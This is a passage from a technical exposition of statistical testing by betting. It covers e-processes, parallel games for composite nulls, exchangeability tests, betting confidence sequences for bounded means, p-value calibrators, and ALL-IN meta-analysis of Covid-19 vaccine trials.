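However, she must base her decision to stop on the ratios alone. Suppose c = 1 and σ = 1. Her expected capital after the second measurement is about 1.04 if the first is exactly 1, and about 0.87 if the first is close to 0. Someone who sees the raw data and goes on only when the first measurement is close to 1 would have an expected capital above 1 under this null distribution. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* uses this t-test as an example of evidence that is invalid for stopping rules based on the full data.

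Universal inference provides a t-test without this restriction. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) develops both kinds of test.

Surprisingly, a bettor who keeps the raw data can learn something from a single measurement. Ramdas and Wang point out that for any number a,

|x| × exp((1 − (x − a)²)/2)

is an e-value for one measurement x. It is the universal inference bet for the alternative that x is normal with mean a and standard deviation 1. If she chooses a = 10 in advance and x turns out to be 10, her e-value is 16.5. A normal distribution centred on 0 can't concentrate much probability near 10, however its standard deviation is chosen, so a correct guess counts against all the null distributions at once. Unlike the test based on ratios, this bet depends on the units of measurement.

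### Parallel games and e-processes

With a composite null hypothesis, requiring the bet in every round to be fair under every null distribution can be too restrictive. Suppose the null hypothesis is again that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, but the alternative is that the coin is fair. Adding the two conditions on a single-toss bet gives h + t ≤ 2, so the bet's expected payoff under a fair coin is at most 1. A bettor who has to meet these conditions on every toss therefore can't expect to gain, however many tosses there are.

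But 20 tosses with ten heads would plainly count against both null distributions. To use this evidence, she plays two games at once, each with its own unit of money. In one she bets on a fair coin against the probability 0.2, and in the other against 0.8. She reports the smaller of her two capitals:

| Tosses so far | Capital against 0.2 | Capital against 0.8 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
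| HT | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| HTT | 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| HTTH | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

After 20 tosses with ten heads, the minimum is 86.7. (With 12 heads it is only 5.4, because the coin with a heads probability of 0.8 then fits better.)

In general, the bettor plays one game against each null distribution and reports her minimum capital across the games. This minimum is an e-process because it never exceeds her capital in the game against the true distribution. When the games use the same alternative, the minimum is the universal inference bet, recalculated after each outcome.

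The minimum needn't be a test supermartingale. After the first head it is 0.625. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.2, the minimum's expected value after the next toss is 1.33, more than twice as much. For a test supermartingale, that expected value could not exceed 0.625. The e-process remains valid because this favourable step follows a head, which is unlikely with this coin and has already cost the bettor money.

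Reverse information projection doesn't automatically give an e-process. With a fair coin as the alternative, the best bet for one toss always pays 1. The best bet for exactly two tosses pays 1.56 if they differ and 0.74 if they match. Each bet is valid for its own sample size. But suppose a bettor stops with 1 if the first toss is a head, and otherwise makes a second toss and reports the two-toss e-value. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, a probability allowed under the null hypothesis, her expected result is 1.08, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-process. Universal inference does give an e-process, so it has an advantage when data collection may stop at any time, even though it is inadmissible at a fixed sample size.

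### Does the order matter?

A binary sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of the same outcomes has the same probability. For example, three ones and two zeros are equally likely to come in any of their ten orders. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. Any e-process that is valid for independent tosses with every fixed bias is therefore also valid for all exchangeable sequences.

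A test supermartingale can't test this hypothesis. Suppose her capital is M, and the next round will change it to A if the outcome is 1 and to B if it is 0. For every probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

pA + (1 − p)B ≤ M.

Letting p approach 1 shows that A is at most M, and letting p approach 0 shows the same for B, so her capital can never rise.

*Testing exchangeability* proves this with a more general argument. A supermartingale that is valid under several distributions is also valid if Reality switches between them from round to round based on earlier outcomes. By switching between coins with different biases, Reality can produce any binary sequence. A test supermartingale for exchangeable sequences is therefore also valid under every alternative, so it has no power against any of them.

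Parallel games solve the problem because each game is played against a single coin throughout. Suppose the alternative is that the sequence alternates strictly, starting with 0. If it does, the capital in the game against bias p is 1 divided by the probability that this coin gives the sequence so far. The capital is smallest in the game against the best-fitting coin. This smallest capital is 4, 6.75, 16 and 28.9 after two, three, four and five outcomes, so a 5% test, which rejects when it reaches 20, rejects on the fifth outcome.

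*Testing exchangeability* covers less rigid patterns by using first-order Markov alternatives, in which the probability of the next outcome depends on the last one. The bettor spreads her money over all such alternatives, and her capital is the resulting average of their likelihoods divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting coin. After t outcomes, she has gained if the best Markov model's likelihood exceeds the best coin's by more than a factor of order t. If the sequence is Markov but not independent, and can't get stuck at one value, the ratio of these two likelihoods grows exponentially and her capital almost surely grows without limit.

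The paper applies this test to rainfall records for 4,404 days in North London from 2007 to 2019. It rained on 59% of the days, and the e-process firmly rejected the hypothesis that the order of wet and dry days was irrelevant.

The same test can detect some departures that it wasn't designed for. In one simulation, 10,000 tosses were independent, but the probability of a 1 was 0.1 for the first 5,000 and 0.4 for the rest, so the ones cluster in the second half. Over the whole record, about 34% of the tosses after a 1 are also 1s, compared with about 22% of the tosses after a 0. A Markov model therefore fits better than any model with a single fixed probability.

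It misses other patterns. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, repeated forever, is completely predictable, but each outcome is followed equally often by a 0 and a 1, and the bettor's capital tends to 0. She can guard against this by dividing her money among models based on the last outcome, the last two outcomes and so on. But no test can detect every departure. If only the first toss uses a different coin, there will never be enough data to show it.

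With Vovk's conformal test martingales, the bettor instead bets on how strange each new observation is compared with the earlier ones. She may define strangeness as she likes. For each new observation, she computes a conformal p-value, the share of all observations so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever distribution produced the data. She can bet against this pattern as one bets on a forecaster's PITs. If temperatures are rising, for example, and she counts high values as strange, new observations keep ranking near the top, and she profits by betting on small p-values.

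Like dividing by the first measurement in the t-test, this discards the details that distinguish one null distribution from another. The bettor has a useful test martingale relative to the conformal p-values, although none exists relative to the raw data. But she must base her stopping decision on the conformal p-values alone, because someone who knows the distribution and sees that the first observation is unusually high can predict that the second will probably rank below it. *Testing exchangeability* describes Vovk's method as particularly suitable for detecting an abrupt change, while its own e-process is designed to detect Markov dependence and allows stopping rules based on all the data.

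### When useful bets exist

A single toss can't provide useful evidence for a fair coin against biases of 0.2 and 0.8, because an equal mixture of the two null distributions is a fair coin. Zhenyuan Zhang, Ramdas and Ruodu Wang proved more generally that, for a finite set of null distributions, a bet with a positive growth rate under Q exists exactly when Q is not a mixture of them. Two tosses of a fair coin meet this condition, because the probability that the tosses differ is 0.5 for a fair coin but 0.32 under both null distributions, and therefore under any mixture of them.

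Larsson and colleagues extend the rule to any null hypothesis. They define the effective null hypothesis as the set of distributions, including those with total probability below 1, under which no valid bet is favourable. A useful bet exists exactly when Q lies outside this set, which can be much larger than the original null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a single observation comes from some finite mixture of normal distributions. The Cauchy distribution isn't such a mixture, but these mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely, so no bet on that observation has a positive growth rate under the Cauchy distribution.

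Besides validity, statisticians sometimes want an e-value to be exact, meaning that its expected value is exactly 1 under every null distribution, or pivotal, meaning that its payoffs have the same probabilities under all of them. The two-toss bet above has both properties, since it pays 1.56 with probability 0.32 and 0.74 with probability 0.68 under either coin. Repeating it on successive pairs of tosses gives a growth rate of only 0.035 per toss. No valid bet can have a higher growth rate than the best bet against only the null distribution closest to Q, which here grows at 0.223 per toss.

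*Asymptotically Lossless Exact and Pivotal E-Values* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that exact and pivotal bets can approach this limit as the number of observations grows. The result covers any finite set of null distributions under continuity conditions, which exclude plain coin tosses, and it answers a question that Zhang and colleagues had left open. In such problems, requiring bets to be exact and pivotal does not lower the long-run growth rate.

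Martingales remain necessary even where a single test martingale fails. In 2020 Ramdas, Johannes Ruf, Martin Larsson and Wouter Koolen proved that every e-process never exceeds the minimum of some collection of test martingales, one for each null distribution, so a bettor loses nothing by playing only parallel games. When there is only one null distribution, the minimum is a single test martingale.

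*Testing exchangeability* shows when she can replace the parallel games with a single series of bets. Under a mild technical condition, some test supermartingale is at least as large as her e-process exactly when the e-process remains valid even if Reality switches between null distributions from round to round. In the example with the fair coin as the alternative, the e-process gets its power from the assumption that the coin stays the same, so a single series of bets can't replace the parallel games.

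This difference also limits newer refinements. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces Ville's inequality with an exact equation to make tests more powerful. The method applies directly to test supermartingales, but it applies to an e-process only through a test supermartingale that generates the e-process or stays above it.

The choice of games also affects power. To test whether data fit a family of distributions, *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) suggests taking the minimum over the null distributions. It cites Hao and Grünwald (2026), who show that bets of the universal inference type can have less power than growth-optimal bets. It proposes adapting the growth-optimal approach to build stronger e-processes.

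## Estimating unknown quantities by betting

To estimate an unknown quantity, a statistician plays a separate game against each possible value, starting each game with one unit of money. At any time, she keeps the values against which her capital has not reached 1/α. A test of a composite hypothesis also uses parallel games, but here she looks at the result of every game, not only the worst one.

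Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. If she bets by Laplace's rule in every game, her capital against the candidate bias θ is

1/(101 × C(100,60) × θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁴⁰).

| Candidate bias | Capital against it | At α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 405 | Drop |
| 0.44 | 21 | Drop |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | Keep |
| 0.60 | 0.12 | Keep |
| 0.70 | 1.17 | Keep |
| 0.75 | 27 | Drop |

She keeps every bias from 0.441 to 0.746. The ordinary 95% interval for a sample of 100 is narrower, from 0.504 to 0.696.

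By Ville's inequality, her capital against the true bias has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so she has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping the true value. She plays infinitely many games but doesn't need to correct for their number, because only the game against the true value can cause this error. Her sets form a confidence sequence, meaning there is at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its guarantee only at a single sample size, because each time it is recomputed after a toss, it is another 5% test that could exclude the true value.

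### Warranties

Shafer describes the same construction using two people. Skeptic knows the true value θ and bets at the prices it implies. The statistician sees only the outcomes. She gives Skeptic a strategy in advance, with instructions for every possible θ, so she can calculate afterwards how much money he would have under each θ. She doesn't know which amount he has, but she doubts that he has multiplied his money by 1,000. She therefore believes that θ is one of the values under which he would have less than 1,000 times his starting money.

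The values for which Skeptic's capital is below 1/α form a (1/α)-warranty set. For example, a 20-warranty that the coin's bias is between 0.441 and 0.746 means that either the bias is in this range or Skeptic has multiplied his capital by at least 20.

Every 95% confidence set is also a 20-warranty set, because the tests used to construct it are all-or-nothing bets. With other bets, a single strategy provides a warranty set at every level, and sets with higher warranties contain those with lower ones. The coin data above also give a 100-warranty set, the range from 0.418 to 0.765.

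Dawid asked whether a warranty set has a property like the coverage of a confidence interval, which is the probability that the interval contains the true value. Shafer answered that it does if each candidate value determines a joint distribution for all the observations. In that case, the (1/α)-warranty set is a (1 − α) confidence set.

When scientists add experiments that nobody planned, the statistician still gets a warranty set, because Skeptic can carry his capital for each θ into the next experiment. But the set has no coverage in the ordinary sense, because unplanned experiments have no joint distribution. Shafer points out that the set misses the true value with upper probability at most α, but he concedes that this only restates the definition of upper probability.

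A statistician who keeps collecting data must also decide whether to readmit a value she has rejected. If her capital against it rises to 25 and then falls to 3, the current warranty set includes it again. But a rejection stands despite later losses, so she may limit her confidence sequence to the values she has never rejected. These sets never grow, but if the early data were misleading, they may exclude a value that fits the complete data well.

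### A hundred measurements with bounded errors

In Shafer's example, a scientist measures a quantity μ repeatedly. She knows only that each error is between −1 and 1 and has an expected value of 0. Skeptic can therefore bet only on the error itself. If he stakes a fraction f of his capital, an error e multiplies the capital by 1 + fe.

To get an interval, he puts half his money on positive errors and half on negative ones. In each half he stakes the fraction tanh λ, for some λ chosen in advance. On the positive side, each error e then multiplies his money by

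1 + e tanh λ ≥ exp(λe − λ²/2).

This holds because exp(λe) is convex, so between −1 and 1 it is at most cosh λ + e sinh λ, and cosh λ is at most exp(λ²/2). If the errors average c over n measurements, this half of his money grows by a factor of at least exp(nλc − nλ²/2). It must grow by a factor of 40 to multiply his total starting money by 20. With the best λ for n measurements, this happens whenever c is at least √(2 ln 40/n), or about 2.72/√n. After 100 measurements, the scientist therefore has a 20-warranty that μ is within 0.272 of their average.

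If Skeptic knew the distribution of the errors, he could buy any payoff that depends on them. For errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible here, an all-or-nothing bet based on the normal approximation would give about ±0.2.

The paper states the 2.72/√n guarantee for every n at once, but no single strategy can achieve that. If the errors are +1 or −1 with equal probability, their average is certain to exceed 2.72/√n eventually, by the law of the iterated logarithm. If a strategy achieved the guarantee, Skeptic's capital would be certain to reach 20 against the true value, which contradicts Ville's inequality. Both ±0.272 and ±0.2 therefore apply to a sample size of 100 chosen in advance.

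Skeptic may keep betting with the λ chosen for 100 measurements, and the resulting intervals are valid at all times. Their half-width after t measurements is ln 40/(0.272t) + 0.136, which is 0.272 at t = 100 and never falls below 0.136.

### Spreading the money over many stakes

The mixture method, applied to λ, removes this limit. It works for any sub-Gaussian data, meaning that for some known σ,

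E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ,

given the earlier observations. Normal data with standard deviation σ satisfy this condition, and so do data confined to an interval of length 2σ. For the measurement errors above, σ is 1.

Let S be the sum of X − μ over t observations. For each λ, exp(λS − λ²σ²t/2) is a test supermartingale. If the statistician spreads her money over λ according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ρ², her total is

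∫ exp(λS − λ²σ²t/2) × exp(−λ²/2ρ²)/√(2πρ²) dλ = exp(ρ²S²/(2(1 + ρ²σ²t)))/√(1 + ρ²σ²t).

The integral has a closed form because the exponent is quadratic in λ. Setting the total equal to 1/α and solving for S/t gives the half-width of the interval around the average:

√( 2(1 + ρ²σ²t)/(ρ²t²) × ln(√(1 + ρ²σ²t)/α) ).

With σ = 1, ρ² = 0.1, t = 100 and α = 0.05, this is √(0.022 × ln 66.3), or about 0.304. The table compares it with the single λ above and with the ordinary interval for normal data.

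| Measurements | Mixture, valid at all times | Single λ tuned to 100, valid at all times | Ordinary interval, valid at one planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 0.620 |
| 100 | 0.304 | 0.272 | 0.196 |
| 1,000 | 0.104 | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.137 | 0.020 |

The mixture interval is slightly wider at 100 measurements and narrower at the other sample sizes shown. Its width relative to the ordinary interval is smallest when ρ²σ²t is near 8.2, where it is about 1.55 times as wide. Someone who expects to stop after about 1,000 measurements could therefore choose ρ² = 0.0082, which lowers the half-width at 1,000 to 0.096 but raises it to 2.8 at ten. She must choose ρ² before seeing the data.

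If the data are normal but σ is unknown, the statistician can instead apply the t-test described earlier to the differences between the data and each candidate mean, keeping the means that it does not reject. Ramdas and colleagues credit Tze Leung Lai with the first closed-form confidence sequence of this type, in 1976. For ten measurements with an average of 1 and a sample standard deviation of 1, the version of the test given earlier produces the interval 1 ± 1.22, while the ordinary t-interval is 1 ± 0.72.

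### Betting on the mean of data between 0 and 1

For data between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound uses σ = 1/2, as if the data were as variable as they could be. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* avoids this by betting on the data directly. In the game against a candidate mean m, each observation X multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(X − m),

where λ can be anything from −1/(1 − m) to 1/m and may depend on earlier observations. If the mean is m, the expected value of this factor is exactly 1. The data need not be independent or keep the same distribution, as long as the mean of each observation, given the earlier ones, is the same. Every test martingale for this hypothesis has this form, so the statistician only has to choose λ.

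Suppose the data are 1, 1, 0, 1 and λ = 0.5. Against a mean of 0.5, each 1 multiplies the capital by 1.25 and the 0 multiplies it by 0.75, which gives 1.46. A positive λ wins against candidates that are too low, and a negative λ wins against those that are too high:

| Candidate mean | Capital with λ = 0.5 | Capital with λ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.24 |

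The statistician therefore puts half her money on each direction and drops a candidate at the 5% level when either half has grown by a factor of 40. After four observations, she cannot drop any candidate. If the same pattern continues for 40 observations, λ = ±0.5 leaves the range from 0.507 to 0.980, and λ = ±1 leaves 0.538 to 0.911. Hoeffding's interval runs from 0.535 to 0.965, so betting gives a wider interval than Hoeffding's with λ = ±0.5 and a narrower one with λ = ±1.

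### How the stake follows the variance

When λ(X − m) is small, the logarithm of the factor is about λ(X − m) − λ²(X − m)²/2. After n observations with average x̄ and variance σ², the logarithm of the capital against a nearby candidate m is therefore about

nλ(x̄ − m) − nλ²σ²/2.

The statistician drops m when this reaches ln(2/α), which happens at a distance from the average of

x̄ − m = ln(2/α)/(nλ) + λσ²/2.

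The distance is smallest when λ = √(2 ln(2/α)/(nσ²)), so she should bet more when the data vary less. In the example with 40 observations, the variance is about 0.19 and the best λ is about 1. If the variance were 0.01, the best λ would be about 4.3.

She doesn't know the variance, so *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* estimates it from earlier observations, starting from a guess of 1/4. It also limits each bet to half or three-quarters of the capital. For a confidence sequence, which has no planned sample size, it replaces n in the formula with t ln(t + 1), so the stakes shrink as data accumulate. A poor variance estimate makes the interval wider but doesn't affect its coverage.

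Dawid had also asked whether any principle should connect the bets against different candidate values. Shafer knew of none and thought the statistician's hunches should decide. For bounded means, however, there is a practical reason to connect the bets. If the statistician uses the same λ for every candidate, apart from the limit on losses, the surviving values always form an interval, so she only needs to find its two ends. The set may have gaps if she chooses λ separately for each candidate.

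### Comparisons with older intervals

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the intervals of Hoeffding and Bernstein are special cases of betting. Hoeffding's uses the payoff exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8). If the mean is m, the expected value of this payoff is usually below 1, so a bettor who pays 1 for it usually overpays, whereas the payoff 1 + λ(X − m) has an expected value of exactly 1.

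Empirical Bernstein intervals, the main earlier alternative, estimate the variance but still use exponential payoffs. For independent data and a fixed large sample, the 95% half-widths approach these limits:

| Method | Half-width multiplied by √n | For data with σ = 0.068 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | 2.96σ | 0.20 |
| Newer empirical Bernstein, and betting with the λ above | 2.72σ | 0.18 |
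| Normal approximation | 1.96σ | 0.13 |

The last column is for Beta(10, 30), a skewed distribution with a mean of 0.25 that *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* uses in its simulations. For this distribution, betting gave tighter fixed-sample intervals and confidence sequences than the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein methods. For fair coin tosses, which have the largest possible variance, the confidence sequences were all about equally wide. Betting has the same large-sample limit as the newer empirical Bernstein interval, so its advantage over that method comes at smaller sample sizes. Part of the advantage is that betting intervals can extend further on one side of the average when the data are skewed.

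The newer empirical Bernstein method remains useful because it has an explicit formula, while a computer has to search for the two ends of the betting interval. As a confidence sequence, the empirical Bernstein method took less than 1/500 of the computing time of an older mixture method whose intervals were about as wide.

### Sampling without replacement

An auditor who draws items from a finite list, as in an election audit, learns something about the remaining items with each draw. If the list has N values with mean m and the first i − 1 draws add up to S, the remaining values must have the mean

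mᵢ = (Nm − S)/(N − i + 1).

The bettor therefore uses the factor 1 + λ(Xᵢ − mᵢ), which is fair when m is the true mean of the list. Suppose the list has ten values and the draws are again 1, 1, 0, 1. For m = 0.5, the values of mᵢ are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and 0.429. With λ = 0.5, the capital is 1.67, compared with 1.46 when the draws come from an unlimited population. Some candidates also become impossible, because the four draws add up to 3, so the mean of the list is at least 0.3, and one draw was 0, so the mean is at most 0.9.

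Hoeffding proved that his interval also applies to sampling without replacement, and Robert Serfling later tightened it. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* reports simulations in which betting matched or clearly beat the best earlier methods for this kind of sampling too. The betting interval shrinks to a single point once the auditor has seen the whole list.

### Matching the normal interval

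At a fixed sample size, betting intervals whose half-width approaches 2.72σ/√n are 39% wider than intervals from the normal approximation. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, eliminated this extra width for large samples while keeping the exact guarantee.

They start from the test that would be best if the data were normal, which rejects a candidate when the standardised average passes 1.96 on one side. At any point before the end, one can calculate the probability that this test will reject, given the data so far, if the candidate is true. Their bettor tries to keep her capital, as a share p of the target, equal to this probability. The target is 40 for each direction at the 5% level, so p starts at 0.025. With φ and Φ the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and v̂ the variance estimate, her stake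 in round i of n is

λ = (φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/p)/√((n − i + 1)v̂),

again with a limit that keeps her capital from going below 0. The first factor falls from 2.34 at the start to 0.80 when she is halfway to the target and 0.20 when she has 90% of it. She risks a large share of her capital when she has little and protects it when she is close to the target. The older strategy uses 2.72 throughout and aims at no particular yes-or-no outcome, so it can finish with money that is useless for reaching a verdict.

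STaR-Bets, another recent method, also recalculates the stake after every observation. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas show that it effectively bets on reaching the target at any time before the deadline. It therefore uses part of its error allowance on data that look extreme early but finish below the cutoff.

They tested 99% intervals on nine distributions. With a million observations, their interval was within 0.81% of the normal width in every case, or within 0.11% with a randomised final threshold. The strongest earlier competitor was Norbert Gaffke's interval, which requires independent data. At smaller sample sizes, the non-randomised betting interval was often wider than Gaffke's for six of the distributions and generally narrower for the three with low variance. The randomised version was narrower on average in most cases.

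In his example, Shafer obtained ±0.2 when Skeptic could buy any payoff and ±0.272 when Skeptic could bet only on the error itself. For large samples, the 2026 strategy reaches the narrower width with bets on the error alone, so most of the difference came from the strategy Shafer used for ±0.272 rather than from the restriction on bets.

The statistician has to fix the sample size and the error rate in advance, though. In large samples, her capital against a candidate outside a narrow zone around the cutoff ends close to 0 or the target, as in an all-or-nothing bet. She gets the narrowest interval for a single study, but she has little capital left for further bets against the values inside it. A single strategy also no longer provides good warranty sets at every level.

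The same paper shows how to guard against another weakness at extremely small error rates. The statistician puts a share h/(n + h) of her money, where h = ln(2/α), on a mixture of constant values of λ. For 1,000 observations at the 5% level, this is less than 0.4% of her money, and the interval's width still approaches the normal width as n grows. If α shrinks exponentially as n grows, the mixture's share becomes substantial, and the interval approaches the narrowest that any method valid for all independent data on [0, 1] can achieve.

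For sampling without replacement, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas adjust the stake for the shrinking uncertainty about the rest of the list. If the sample is half of a large list, the normal interval is about 0.71 times as wide as it would be for an unlimited population, and their betting interval approaches the same width. In their simulations, their interval was substantially narrower than the earlier betting interval for moderate and large lists.

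### When the data have no known bounds

All these intervals need a known range or a known σ. An exact guarantee requires some such restriction, because a sufficiently rare and large value can shift the mean without appearing in the sample. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) addresses exact guarantees for data without a known range.

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) instead replaces the exact guarantee with an approximate one. An ordinary interval based on the central limit theorem is only approximately valid, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows. An asymptotic confidence sequence extends this approximate validity to all times simultaneously. To compute the simplest version, the statistician takes the mixture formula with σ = 1 and multiplies the half-width by the sample standard deviation.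 The result is an explicit formula that requires only weak assumptions about the data's moments.

In exchange, she has no guaranteed coverage at any particular sample size, and early intervals can be badly wrong. Suppose 1% of the values are 100 and the rest are 0, so the mean is 1. With probability 0.605, the first 50 observations are all 0. The sample standard deviation is then 0, and the interval contains only 0. A larger first sample makes this less likely, but no fixed size is large enough for every distribution.

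Someone who can use the median instead of the mean needs neither bounds nor approximations. If q is the median of a continuous distribution, each observation falls at or below q with probability 1/2, so betting against q is the same as betting against a fair coin. If the statistician bets by Laplace's rule on 100 observations, her capital reaches 20 when at most 34 or at least 66 of them are at or below q. Her 95% confidence set therefore runs from the 35th smallest observation to the 66th. The usual interval for a sample size fixed in advance runs from the 40th to the 61st.

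## Combining evidence across studies and hypotheses

A statistician who has several e-values against the same hypothesis can combine them by multiplying or by averaging. Multiplying is valid if each later bet was fair given the earlier results. Averaging is always valid, but it usually gives a smaller e-value.

### When to multiply and when to average

Suppose two laboratories test the same null hypothesis, one after the other. The first gets an e-value E₁. The second then chooses a bet whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, given what the first laboratory found, and gets E₂. For any particular E₁, the expected value of the product is therefore at most E₁, and so

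E[E₁E₂] = E[E₁ × E[E₂ | E₁]] ≤ E[E₁] ≤ 1.

The second laboratory may have started its study only because E₁ looked promising. If it had not run the study, E₂ would have been 1, which also satisfies the condition. The argument extends to any number of laboratories and is the basis for optional continuation.

The rule fails when the e-values come from the same data. If two analysts both bet on heads for the same toss of a fair coin, each at 2 euros or nothing, the product is 4 with probability 1/2 and its expected value is 2. The average is still valid, because expected values add up whatever the dependence. For any weight w between 0 and 1, fixed in advance,

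E[wE₁ + (1 − w)E₂] = wE[E₁] + (1 − w)E[E₂] ≤ 1.

Several teams that analyse the same public data set can report the average of their e-values. Koning points out that ordinary tests don't combine this way. A 5% test is equivalent to a bet that pays either 20 or nothing, so the average of two such tests can be 10, which is neither a rejection nor a non-rejection at the 5% level.

Averaging a strong result with a weak one can halve it. But Vovk and Wang prove in *E-values* that, if nothing is known about how the e-values depend on each other, no valid rule that treats them alike can give a result that is both above 1 and higher than their average. Suppose a rule turns the e-values 6 and 2 into 5, although their average is 4. Now suppose that two e-values are 6 and 2, in random order, with probability 1/4, and are both 0 otherwise. Each has an expected value of 1/4 × 4 = 1, so each is valid.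 The rule ignores the order, so it returns 5 at least a quarter of the time. Its expected value is then at least 1.25, which is above 1, so the rule is not valid. The same construction works for any number of e-values.

A combining rule can exceed the average only where the rule's own result is 1 or less. For example, a rule that always returns 1 exceeds the average whenever the average is below 1, but it never provides any evidence. Ramdas and Wang note that the geometric mean is also valid, though it never exceeds the average.

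A statistician can also combine independent or successive e-values with rules that mix multiplying and averaging. Suppose three studies have e-values of 6, 4 and 0.1. The product is 2.4 and the average is 3.4. Multiplying each pair and averaging the three results gives (24 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 8.3. This result is higher because the 0.1 lowers only two of the three pairs. It is a valid e-value if the statistician chose the rule beforehand. If all the e-values are at least 1, no valid rule gives more than the product.

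### From p-values to e-values and back

Most published studies report p-values, and a statistician who wants to combine them with e-values has to convert them. A calibrator is a decreasing function f, fixed in advance, that turns any p-value into an e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the expected value of f(p) is the area under f. The condition is therefore

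∫₀¹ f(p) dp ≤ 1.

The reciprocal 1/p fails this condition because its expected value is infinite. The area under its curve grows by ln 10, about 2.3, each time the lower limit moves ten times closer to 0. The function 1/√p − 1 meets the condition because the area under 1/√p from 0 to 1 is 2, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.

| P-value | 1/√p − 1 | (1 − p + p ln p)/(p(ln p)²) | 1/p, not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
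| 0.05 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 4.5 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 999 | 5,239 | 1,000,000 |

Both calibrators are the adjusters described earlier for a bettor's maximum capital, applied to 1/p. The second averages the simpler calibrators κp^(κ−1) over all κ between 0 and 1. Some researchers instead report the largest value any κ gives, which is 53 for a p-value of 0.001. *E-values* warns that this is an upper bound for that family and not an e-value, because nobody could have known the best κ beforehand.

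No calibrator exceeds 1/p at any p-value. A calibrator can equal 1/p at a single value, say 0.05, but only if it equals 20 for every p-value up to 0.05 and 0 for all larger ones, which makes it the all-or-nothing bet again. A researcher who named the 5% level in advance and gets a p-value of 0.05 therefore has an e-value of 20 instead of about 3.5.

The only sensible way to convert an e-value e to a p-value is to take the reciprocal 1/e, capped at 1. This is a valid p-value by Markov's inequality, and every other valid conversion gives a p-value at least as large. It also loses a lot of evidence. In the earlier example, the measurement has standard deviation 10, the null hypothesis puts the mean at 0, and the bettor bets on a mean of 20. Her e-value reaches 20 when the measurement is about 25. The reciprocal gives a p-value of 0.05, while the ordinary p-value for 25 is about 0.006. Converting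 that ordinary p-value with 1/√p − 1 gives an e-value of only about 11.7, so she should have kept the original. Converting a p-value of 0.01 to an e-value this way and back gives 0.11.

These losses complicate comparisons between e-values and p-values. Vovk and Wang simulated 10,000 observations with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and tested the hypothesis that the mean was 0. They multiplied e-values for the individual observations, and separately combined p-values by Fisher's method, the classical way to merge independent p-values. For roughly the first 2,000 observations, the reciprocal of Fisher's p-value was larger than the product of the e-values, and then the product caught up. But the reciprocal isn't an e-value, and the product was larger than even the overoptimistic bound on the e-value that Fisher's p-value could be converted into.

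### ALL-IN meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies of one question. ALL-IN meta-analysis, short for "Anytime Live and Leading INterim", does this by multiplying e-values, including those from trials still running. Ter Schure and Grünwald invented the method, and their paper *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) explains the bet behind an e-value using single trials of Covid-19 vaccines.

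In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for vaccines that cut the risk of Covid-19 by at least 50%, with evidence against a reduction of 30% or less. Suppose equal numbers of people get the vaccine and a placebo. If the vaccine cuts the risk by 30%, the probability that the next person to fall ill was vaccinated is 70/170, or 0.41. If it cuts the risk by 50%, the probability is 50/150, or 0.33. Someone who bets on 50% against 30% therefore multiplies her money by 0.81 for each case in the vaccine group and by 1.13 for each case in the placebo group.

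A 1-euro bet would have grown to about 118 million euros on the Pfizer/BioNTech trial, which had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The same bet would have grown to 1.84 euros on CureVac's trial, which had 83 and 145. CureVac had planned its final analysis for 160 cases and hoped for a 60% reduction. Under those assumptions the bet's implied target was about 104 euros, so 1.84 was a poor result. Ter Schure and Grünwald calculated that the trial's ordinary confidence interval for the reduction ran from 25% to 57%, which didn't exclude 30%. CureVac had then used up its error allowance, but a bettor could have staked the 1.84 euros on another trial of the same vaccine.

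The first actual ALL-IN meta-analyses asked whether BCG, an old vaccine against tuberculosis, also protects against Covid-19. The one for healthcare workers went like this:

1. A steering committee that had seen no results fixed the smallest effect of interest and the threshold. The effect was a hazard ratio of 0.8, which means that vaccinated workers catch Covid-19 at a rate 20% lower than the others. The threshold was an e-value of 400.
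2. Each trial's cases so far gave a likelihood ratio of that effect to no effect. A trial without any cases yet counted as 1.
3. The statisticians multiplied the ratios across trials. They did this once for benefit and once for harm, because one of those two bets usually loses, and reinvesting across them would waste the winnings of the other.
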